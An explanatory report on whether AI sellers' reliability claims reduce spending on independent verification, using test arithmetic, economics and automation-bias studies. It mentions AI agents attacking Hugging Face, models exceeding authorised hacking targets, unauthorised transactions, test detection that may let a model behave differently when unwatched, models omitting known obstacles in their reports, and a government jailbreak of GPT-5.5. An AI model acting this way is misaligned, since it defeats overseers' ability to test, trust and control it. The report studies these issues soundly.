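# How claims of AI reliability affect willingness to fund verification

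## What is claimed about AI reliability, and who pays to check it?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) often tell the public that their systems are accurate, safe or well tested, and officials and journalists repeat these reliability claims. Verification means checking whether a system does what its seller says, and somebody has to pay for it. If enough people believe the claims, they may see less reason to pay. Research on this possibility comes from economics, psychology and political science, and little of it deals directly with AI budgets.

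In *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model of that name on 3 September 2026, OpenAI called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" (an aligned model acts as its developer and users intend). Part of its evidence was a hacking test in which the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products. Astra did so 0% of the time.

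OpenAI built the test after some of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company took the hardest problems from an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI then planted a second flag in the infrastructure around the test, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the planted flags in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

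A buyer who wants to rely on that zero would first need to know the number of runs. If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A clean record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3% over 100 runs, or about 0.3% over 1,000, and those limits hold only for tasks like the ones in the test. A hacking test is also of little use to a buyer who wants Astra to handle invoices. The same card includes a more relevant test, a set of deliberately tricky tasks in ordinary workplace software, in which Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, or 4.3% with the instructions that tell it when to ask for approval.

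A legislator has a different problem, because a law or budget covers many systems and uses at once. The legislator needs to know whether anyone without a stake in the result has repeated the test, and whether a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The AI publication Transformer reported that outside testers were less reassured about Astra than OpenAI was, partly because the model so often detects that it is being tested.

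### Reliability, capability and safety

Launch posts tend to conflate capability, reliability and safety. Capability is what a system can do at its best, reliability is how often it fails in use, and safety is how bad the failures are.

Google DeepMind released an exam on 24 November 2026 that separates capability from reliability by asking a model the same easy questions many times. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer across the repeated tries was enough. When every try had to be correct, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The two scores can differ widely because a model that answers correctly with probability p on each of k independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and every time with probability pᵏ.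 For p = 0.95 and k = 10, these probabilities are almost 100% and about 60%. The exam covers a narrow range of questions, and scores depend on how much computing each model uses per answer, so the 92.4% score does not predict reliability in legal research or a long coding job.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attempts a fuller measurement for agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Those models are older than Astra, so the paper's method is now more useful than its scores. It defines "reliability" more broadly than a failure rate, to include whether an agent behaves the same way twice, copes with small changes in its surroundings and can predict when it is likely to be wrong. Its measure of consistent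 outcomes takes the success rate p on each task and averages (2p − 1)² across tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task scores 0, while one that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, and a buyer can at least plan for a failure that is predictable.

Rabanser and colleagues compute safety as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of tasks therefore scores 0.975, the same as an agent that commits grave ones in 2.5%, though few buyers would be indifferent between the two. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging can hide a rare catastrophe. Rare but severe failures seem to be normal for agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as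 benign and some as catastrophic.

Rare failures are expensive to rule out. One of the engineering standards that Rabanser and colleagues survey requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that by testing alone takes about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure. A claim about average accuracy can be true even if nobody has paid for any of those runs.

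### Four forms of claim

Reliability claims come as numbers, comparisons, endorsements and flat assurances, and the launch of Astra supplied all four.

Reports of a reliability figure can leave out what it measures. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for Sol. A hallucination usually means any falsehood that a model presents as fact, but the text of the post describes a test of misleading claims that the model makes about its own abilities. Astra did three times better than Sol on that test, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2, so the figure appears to cover only what the model gets wrong about itself. The Next Web (2026) reported it as Astra's hallucination rate. A reader could easily conclude that the model is right about the world 96% of the time, which nobody had measured.

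Comparisons have a different weakness, which is that they don't show whether the better model is reliable enough. On OpenAI's own test of safe computer use, Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4% of tasks, against 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The comparison was reasonably fair, because OpenAI ran both models in the same generic software and without the extra protections of its products. But if a buyer can tolerate only one failure in a thousand, Astra's failure rate on these deliberately hard tasks is 24 times that limit.

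The value of an endorsement depends on what the endorser tested. OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. This praise has outside testing behind it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is independently run. But the benchmark measures how well a model finds its way through unfamiliar environments, which is capability rather than reliability. The praise closest to reliability came from companies that had tried the model in their own work. For instance, Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey said that it "surfaces unsupported assumptions". Critics use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general progress or weak evidence as proof of safety. A capability endorsement on a page about trustworthiness makes it easy to mistake capability for safety,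 even if nobody intends it.

Unqualified assurances of reliability give readers nothing to check. FOX Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Astra sets "a new standard" for safety. OpenAI used the phrase again in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this time for professional work. Sometimes an assurance is true because its maker has narrowed what it covers. The start-up TypeSafe AI advertises its model Jev as having no hallucinations. Neely's *TypeSafe AI Jev* (2026), a consultant's commentary, pointed out that Jev writes no text and only picks from a fixed set of labels, which makes the promise close to true by definition. Jev can presumably still pick the wrong label.

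### Kinds of verification and who pays

Most published figures on AI reliability come from testing before release. An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, usually reported as a score or a finding about risk. A system card is a developer's report on a model's evaluations and safety measures at release. The developer pays for its own evaluations and decides which results go into the launch post. OpenAI is fairly candid in its system cards about what the scores mean. In the Astra card, it warns several times that it built its tests from difficult cases, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use. It also corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after launch, when it found that it had set up the test wrongly.

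Verification is independent when the body doing it neither sells the system nor depends on the seller for the result. DeepMind's exam does not qualify, because DeepMind's parent company sells models that took part, although two OpenAI models beat Google's best, which counts in the exam's favour. Governments pay for bodies that do qualify. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In June 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House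 Science* (2026).

Public funding does not guarantee access to a model, however. When the government-funded AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's refusals. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

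An audit checks a developer's records and procedures against a standard. It can establish whether the developer ran the tests it reported, and the auditor doesn't have to repeat them all. The developer often pays for the audit, as companies do for financial audits, so the auditor has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A large buyer or a regulator could pay instead.

Monitoring continues after the sale. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour whenever outside customers' copies of Astra use tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Buyers also spend resources on monitoring, mostly working hours that no budget records as verification. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking its output.

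After a failure, a company may pay for its own investigation, as OpenAI did when it wrote its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. A government can pay for an outside inquiry, as it does after an air crash. A charity can pay researchers to study failures that neither the seller nor any single buyer wants to spend money on, and it can fund public benchmarks for the same reason.

### From a claim to a budget

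The hypothesis that reliability claims reduce spending on verification involves three steps. A claim changes what people believe about a system, the belief changes how much they want to check it, and that desire changes a budget. The effects multiply, so if each step passed on half of the change before it, an eighth would reach the budget. If any step passed on nothing, the claim would have no effect by this route.

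Experiments can directly test whether claims about reliability change what people believe. Researchers show randomly chosen groups different statements about the same system and ask each group how often they expect it to fail. News coverage such as the 4.2% story shows only that a claim circulated, not whether anyone believed it.

The most direct evidence on how belief in a machine's reliability affects the wish to check it comes from observing people work with machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that people believe to be reliable. Silence is a problem with current agents. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), cites OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than Astra to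 omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who reads such a report and looks no further shows automation bias. Researchers also use surveys to test whether reassurance lowers citizens' support for oversight. A fall in support for public regulation caused by voluntary action or private assurance is called crowding out.

Checking less can be reasonable. A test is worth at most the expected loss it would avoid, which economists call the value of information, and there is less loss to avoid when a system actually fails less often. Belief in a system's reliability can also justify more checking, because people give more important work to a system they trust and then have more to lose. OpenAI fits the hypothesis poorly, since it announced a 0% failure rate and expanded its monitoring in the same week. A recent public failure and a model with much greater hacking ability probably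 influenced that expansion more than the score did.

The link between how much checking people want and how much a government funds is the hardest to study, because a government passes few AI testing budgets and many things change between one and the next. Studying it requires records of appropriations, staffing, contracts, and what legislators said when they voted. Laboratory results cannot replace these records, because a volunteer who skips a check in an experiment is not deciding how to divide public money. But the public record would not show whether an official believed a company's claim, since an official who privately doubts it can still quote it to justify a cut made for other reasons.

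Testing budgets could be low for four reasons other than reliability claims. General spending limits would reduce funding for testing bodies along with agencies that have nothing to do with AI. Legislators who object to regulation on principle will oppose a testing agency whether AI works well or badly, and can be expected to keep opposing it after a visible failure. Companies may also lobby on grounds unrelated to reliability, such as compliance costs or competition with China, which would appear in their submissions. Finally, testing bodies compete for staff with the companies whose models they test, so a budget can stay small or go unspent because they can't find people to hire.

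These explanations overlap in practice, and CAISSI shows how hard they are to tell apart from outside. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The vacancy could come from a shortage of candidates or from low priority, and the White House request looks more like a wish for political control than confidence in the technology. Whatever the reason CAISSI stopped publishing, the public has fewer independent findings to compare with developers' claims about their own models.

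## When is checking a supposedly reliable system worth the money?

A test is worth buying if the expected loss that it prevents is greater than its price. Let p be the probability that a system has a serious defect, d the chance that the test finds the defect, L the loss that the buyer avoids by finding it in time, and c the cost of the test. The buyer should pay when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a hospital group plans to install an AI system. A serious defect would cost the group $100 million, and a $2 million test would find such a defect 80% of the time. The test breaks even if the chance of a defect is 2.5%, since 0.025 × 0.8 × $100 million is $2 million. If the group puts the chance at 10%, it expects the test to save $8 million. If advertising lowers that estimate to 1%, the expected saving falls to $800,000, which is less than the test costs, and the group drops the test.

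Whether a test is worth the money also depends on any delay it causes, which can matter more than the tester's fee. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* makes this point about self-driving cars, since human drivers keep crashing during the delay.

This version of the rule assumes that the buyer will install the system unless the test finds a defect, and that the test never fails a sound system. Suppose a sound system would earn the hospital group $20 million. A sceptical buyer who thinks that half of such systems are defective won't install one untested, and even a pass would only bring the purchase to break-even, so the test is worth nothing. If a reassuring claim lowers this buyer's estimate from 50% to 30%, a pass would make the system worth installing, and the test would be worth $8 million. The same claim can therefore increase demand for testing among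 sceptics and reduce it among people who were going to buy anyway. A study that averaged the two groups could find no effect.

A claim of reliability can also raise L. If it halves p but leads the buyer to trust the system with three times as much, the test becomes 50% more valuable.

### How far a claim should move a buyer

The fall from 10% to 1% in the estimated chance of a defect was far too large for an ordinary advertisement to justify. If 100 of 1,000 systems are defective, and sellers advertise 95% of the sound systems and 80% of the defective ones as reliable, buyers see advertisements for 855 sound systems and 80 defective ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an advertised system is defective is 80/935, or about 8.6%, so the test is still worth about $6.8 million.

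For the claim to justify a belief of 1%, sellers would have to make it about 11 times as often for sound systems as for defective ones. Even dropping the test would require a ratio above 4.3. A flat assurance is unlikely to reach that ratio, because it costs a seller almost nothing to make. A warranty is better evidence, since a seller who promises to pay for failures expects to pay more if the system is defective. When nearly all sellers advertise, a missing claim is also informative. In this example, 20 of the 65 unadvertised systems (31%) are defective.

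Sometimes cutting verification is the right decision. Suppose an outside laboratory has already run the 80% test on the hospital group's system and found no defect. All 900 sound systems would pass that test, along with 20 of the 100 defective ones, so the chance of a defect is now 20/920, or 2.2%. A second test that also caught 80% of the remaining defects would be worth $1.7 million but cost $2 million, so the buyer should skip it. That is the right decision even if the system later turns out to be defective. A fall in spending after a reliability claim is therefore a problem only if the evidence behind the claim was too weak to justify the cut.

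### The price of confirming that failures are rare

Many reliability claims are about how often a system fails, so a single trial cannot settle them. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If each trial costs $50, mostly to pay someone to judge the output, the full test costs $1.5 million.

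The seller can claim one failure in a million instead of one in 10,000 at no extra cost, but confirming the stronger claim costs 100 times as much. That is $150 million, more than the hospital group could lose from the defect.

Even these prices are optimistic, because they are based on a test with no failures. One failure raises the number of trials needed for the same bound from 30,000 to about 47,000. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses, ten times better than required, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

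Drug regulation uses the same arithmetic. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance is for companies to use 3/n as the upper limit on a side effect's frequency when the effect appears only after a drug goes on sale. This can make the side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial with no cases gives a high limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a report of zero errors in an AI launch post.

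*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives an extreme example from aviation, a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

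Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a possible shortcut called a reliability growth model. Programmers fix each bug as it appears, and the model extrapolates future reliability from the improving record. In one program, they would have had to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate, and finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years.

The exception was a slow system that testers could run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. This might help with some AI work, such as sorting a daily batch of documents. But Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

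Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). AAfter 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer is therefore justified in expecting only even odds of another 1,000. To expect even odds of another million after the same 1,000 hours of testing, an observer must have more or less believed the system was that reliable before testing began.

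Reliability claims have the most influence where testing is weakest, because confidence that a test cannot supply has to come from elsewhere, such as the seller's reputation. Littlewood and Strigini accept past success as evidence, but only limited evidence. After n successes in n earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%, far below the confidence that a flight system needs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

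Extreme reliability targets can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

Cars fail more often than aircraft, which makes them easier to test, but testing them is still difficult. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as American human drivers, or safer. In 2013, those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

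| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate better than the human rate, if the true improvement is 20% (with 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

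A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

Ten years later, the evidence has come largely from the cars in service. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Differences this large can be detected much sooner than a 20% improvement. But Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

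These are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, has now checked them independently. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, very close to Waymo's own figure. Crashes that a person would typically report to the police were 68% less frequent overall, but results ranged from a 76% reduction in Phoenix to a slight increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Another study of injury crashes in the same cities would probably be worth less than this one was, but a study of deaths, or of roads where Waymo has not driven, could still be worth a lot.

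### Why AI models are harder to test

The 3/n bound applies only to a system that doesn't change, and AI companies change their models often. GPT-6.2 Astra was already being scored on Google DeepMind's exam less than twelve weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. If the hospital group's $100 million is the loss from a year of use, but each version stays in service for twelve weeks, testing one version covers only about $23 million of that loss. The break-even value of p then rises from 2.5% to about 11%, so even a buyer who ignored the advertising and kept their estimate of p at 10% would skip the test.

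Some of what a tester learns about one version of a system will apply to the next, but not necessarily all of it. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without trouble. Waymo has the same difficulty, and most of its analyses pool miles from many software releases because separating them would leave too little data on each. It relies on a separate process to approve each new version before release.

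Tests also have to resemble real use, because a program's reliability depends on where people use it. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure reliability in one setting and predict it in another. Waymo's record comes from pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), so it is weak evidence of how its cars would perform on country lanes. OpenAI's tests are deliberately difficult, so they don't measure reliability in ordinary use, but hard cases are good for finding defects, which raises d.

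A large number of trials can also be misleading. If a tester writes 300 tasks and rewords each one 100 times, the total is 30,000 trials, but a model that handles one wording will usually handle the others. In the worst case, there are only 300 independent trials, and a record with no failures supports an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate instead of 0.01%.

The most awkward problem is that a model, unlike flight software, may behave differently when it detects a test. Outside testers were worried about this with Astra. Suppose test detection cuts d, the chance that testing catches a defect, from 80% to 40%. The break-even value of p, the probability of a defect, then doubles to 5%, so the test is a worse purchase, and a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to only 6.3%. If the defect is that the model misbehaves only when it detects no test, d could be close to zero. More trials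 would then shrink the 3/n bound without giving the buyer any information about how the model behaves outside tests. The money would be better spent on tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work, or on monitoring it in use.

### Who pays for a test that everyone can use?

Buyers can underfund a test even if they don't believe any of the advertising. Suppose ten hospital groups are considering the same system, each with $20 million at stake. At p = 10% and d = 80%, a $2 million test is worth $1.6 million to each group, so none will pay for it alone. The test is worth $16 million to all ten together, and they could split the cost at $200,000 each.

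But if the result will be public, each group would prefer the other nine to pay, because it could then read the result and keep its $200,000. If every group reasons this way, nobody orders the test. Economists call this free riding, and the usual remedies are compulsory fees, legal mandates and public funding.

In this example, all ten groups still believe the chance of a defect is 10%, so low spending on shared tests is not evidence that reliability claims have worked. But a persuasive claim can make the problem worse. If all ten come to believe the chance is 1%, the test is worth only $1.6 million to them combined, and agreeing to share its cost would no longer make sense to them.

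The buyers' calculation also omits harm to other people. If a defect in one group's system would cost patients $30 million that the group never has to repay, testing is worth $4 million to the group and its patients together, but the group counts only its own $1.6 million. This is an argument for public funding of testing even when a buyer has good reasons not to pay for it.

### When the seller chooses the test

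A seller can spread the cost of one test over all its customers, so it is the natural party to pay. But a seller that pays for the test also chooses what to test and what to publish. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that this need not hurt buyers if sellers can prove what they say.

Suppose four sellers have systems that fail 1, 2, 3 and 4 times in 1,000 uses, and each can prove its own rate at no cost. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average of 2.5, so the two best sellers gain by publishing. Buyers then assume that the remaining two average 3.5, so the third seller also gains by publishing. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer that its system fails 4 times in 1,000. Through this process, known as unravelling, buyers would learn every failure rate without paying for a test.

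Unravelling, in which companies disclose their results because buyers treat silence as bad news, depends on buyers knowing that there is a result to hide. With AI, a buyer often can't tell whether a company ran a test and withheld the result or never ran it, so a company with bad results can hide among those with none. A company may even prefer not to run a test if it would be under pressure to publish the result. Many buyers may also not notice the silence. Unravelling has not happened with driverless cars. According to IIHS, Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and the other companies do not.

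Publishing only the best result can make a pass much weaker evidence of reliability. In the hospital example, one pass on the 80% test lowered the chance of a defect from 10% to 2.2%. Suppose the seller can run five independent versions of the test and publish any pass. A defective system has a 20% chance of passing each version, so its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A buyer who knows this should lower the chance of a defect only to about 7%, and an independent test is still worth $5.6 million. If the buyer instead believes the published pass was the only attempt, they will wrongly skip the independent test.

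A seller who designs the test keeps an advantage even if every result is published. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, models this situation. A sender chooses in advance what kind of evidence to produce, and the receiver sees the result whatever it is and reasons perfectly. The sender can still influence the receiver's decision by choosing how informative the evidence will be.

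Suppose the seller wants as many systems as possible to reach the hospital group without an independent test. The group initially puts the chance of a defect, p, at 10% and will skip its own test if p falls to 2.5%. The seller's best choice is a test that passes every sound system and 23% of the defective ones. A pass then lowers p to 2.5%, and 92.3% of systems pass, compared with 90% under a perfect test. This can happen without any mistake by the hospital group or any lie by the seller. The seller has no reason to make its test stricter, even if that would cost nothing, because a stricter test would clear fewer systems.

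## Do people check less when told a machine is reliable?

The buyers in the hospital example revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, so they respond to a claim by the right amount. Psychologists have studied for more than thirty years how real people behave with machines that are mostly right. People tend to monitor a machine less closely when it performs steadily and other work competes for their attention. They also follow its advice more often when they are told it is accurate, although this effect shrinks once they have seen it perform.

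Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which means acting on a machine's advice. Checking differs from both, because a person can look carefully for other evidence and then still rely on the advice. Only checking resembles verification, and few of the experiments measure it directly.

### Monitoring a machine that rarely fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The subjects steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well the subjects noticed the malfunctions it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some subjects and alternated between low and high every ten minutes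 for others. After about 20 minutes, subjects with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks. Some of it may be sensible, since a pilot with three tasks should spend less time on the one a machine usually handles. The experiments varied how the routine behaved, not what people were told about it, so they show the effect of experience rather than of a reliability claim.

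Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied omission errors, in which people fail to act because an automated aid gave no warning, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid when it is wrong. They assigned 80 student volunteers to use a basic flight simulator either with an automated aid or with only the flight instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those with only the instruments.

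Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency among experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In their account, complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people focus their attention.

### The effect of the claim alone

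To isolate the effect of a claim, researchers have to change what people hear about a machine while keeping the machine the same. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, did this with a model that predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each subject made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then switch. All subjects saw the same model predictions, but some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others heard that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Halfway through the 40 tasks, subjects learned how accurate they and the model had been so far.

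Before that feedback, subjects who heard 90% or 95% followed the model more often than those who heard 60%, 70% or no figure. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback, and 1.4% after it. Two further experiments changed how well the model performed.

| Subjects | Accuracy they heard | Accuracy they then saw | Did the stated figure still affect reliance? |
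|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Only among those who saw 100% |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at every level |

The results of the second and third experiments seem to conflict for subjects who saw a poor performance. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% in the second experiment was too small to produce a detectable effect, since one appeared when they widened the gap to 50% and 90%.

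Following a model more often because of a high accuracy figure can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the model is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 86%

If the model's accuracy is only 60%, the chance is 50%. A person who believes the higher figure should therefore switch every time, while one who believes the lower figure gains nothing on average by switching. The figures in the experiment were true, as the researchers had built four models and measured their accuracy on 500 other daters.

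People may even have given the claim too little weight after the feedback. A model that gets 16 of 20 tasks right could have a true accuracy from about 56% to 94%, so the feedback was compatible with most of the figures subjects had heard. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment and warned that people may rely too much on what they see in a few trials. A buyer who tries an AI system for an afternoon and likes it could make the same mistake, and the trial would then discourage testing more than the advertisement would.

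These experiments show that a reliability claim can change behaviour even when the machine's output stays the same. They are weaker evidence about verification, because the subjects couldn't look up the answer and could only decide whose guess to prefer. The stakes were also tiny. Paying some subjects ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, but Yin and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when lives depend on the decision.

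### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike a speed-dating predictor, a language model can argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, for which the researchers kept data from 123 psychology students, the adviser was a language model. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much influence it had gained or lost.

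When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. People must have started with some trust in the models, but it could have come from using chatbots as easily as from hearing claims about them.

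Jones and colleagues chose difficult questions. An earlier group of students had answered only 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing, with average confidence of 64%. The researchers also told participants not to consult outside sources. The results therefore describe people who can neither spot an error nor look up the answer, and probably overstate the danger for questions that a quick search would answer.

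Wrong advice can mislead even doctors. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3% in that group and 84.9% in the other, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors reduced accuracy only on the three cases where they were planted, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower.

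All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. The course did not protect them completely. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap could reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

Dratsch and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a reputation for reliability in an experiment with 27 radiologists. They told the radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting ratings for 50 mammograms, but they had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most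 experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show how much of the deference came from seeing them.

Experience seems to protect doctors from an AI tool's mistakes more when they form their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. When the tool explained its reasoning fluently, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if its answer was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. If those figures are comparable, the explanations help laypeople on average only when the tool is right more than about 62% of the time. Experienced doctors held steady when the tool convincingly explained a wrong answer, while medical students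 deferred more. But even the experienced doctors deferred noticeably more when they saw the tool's answer before forming their own.

### Confident wording, uncertainty and citations

Every answer from a language model makes an implicit claim about its own reliability through its tone. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct after reading its explanations. The researchers scored these judgements by expected calibration error. This measure sorts N answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps:

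ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share correct − average confidence|

where n is the number of answers in a group. If people are 80% confident in a set of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 points. People's error was much larger than the error in the models' own internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, most of it came from believing that the models were more accurate than they were. The models held useful information about their own uncertainty that their standard explanations did not pass on.

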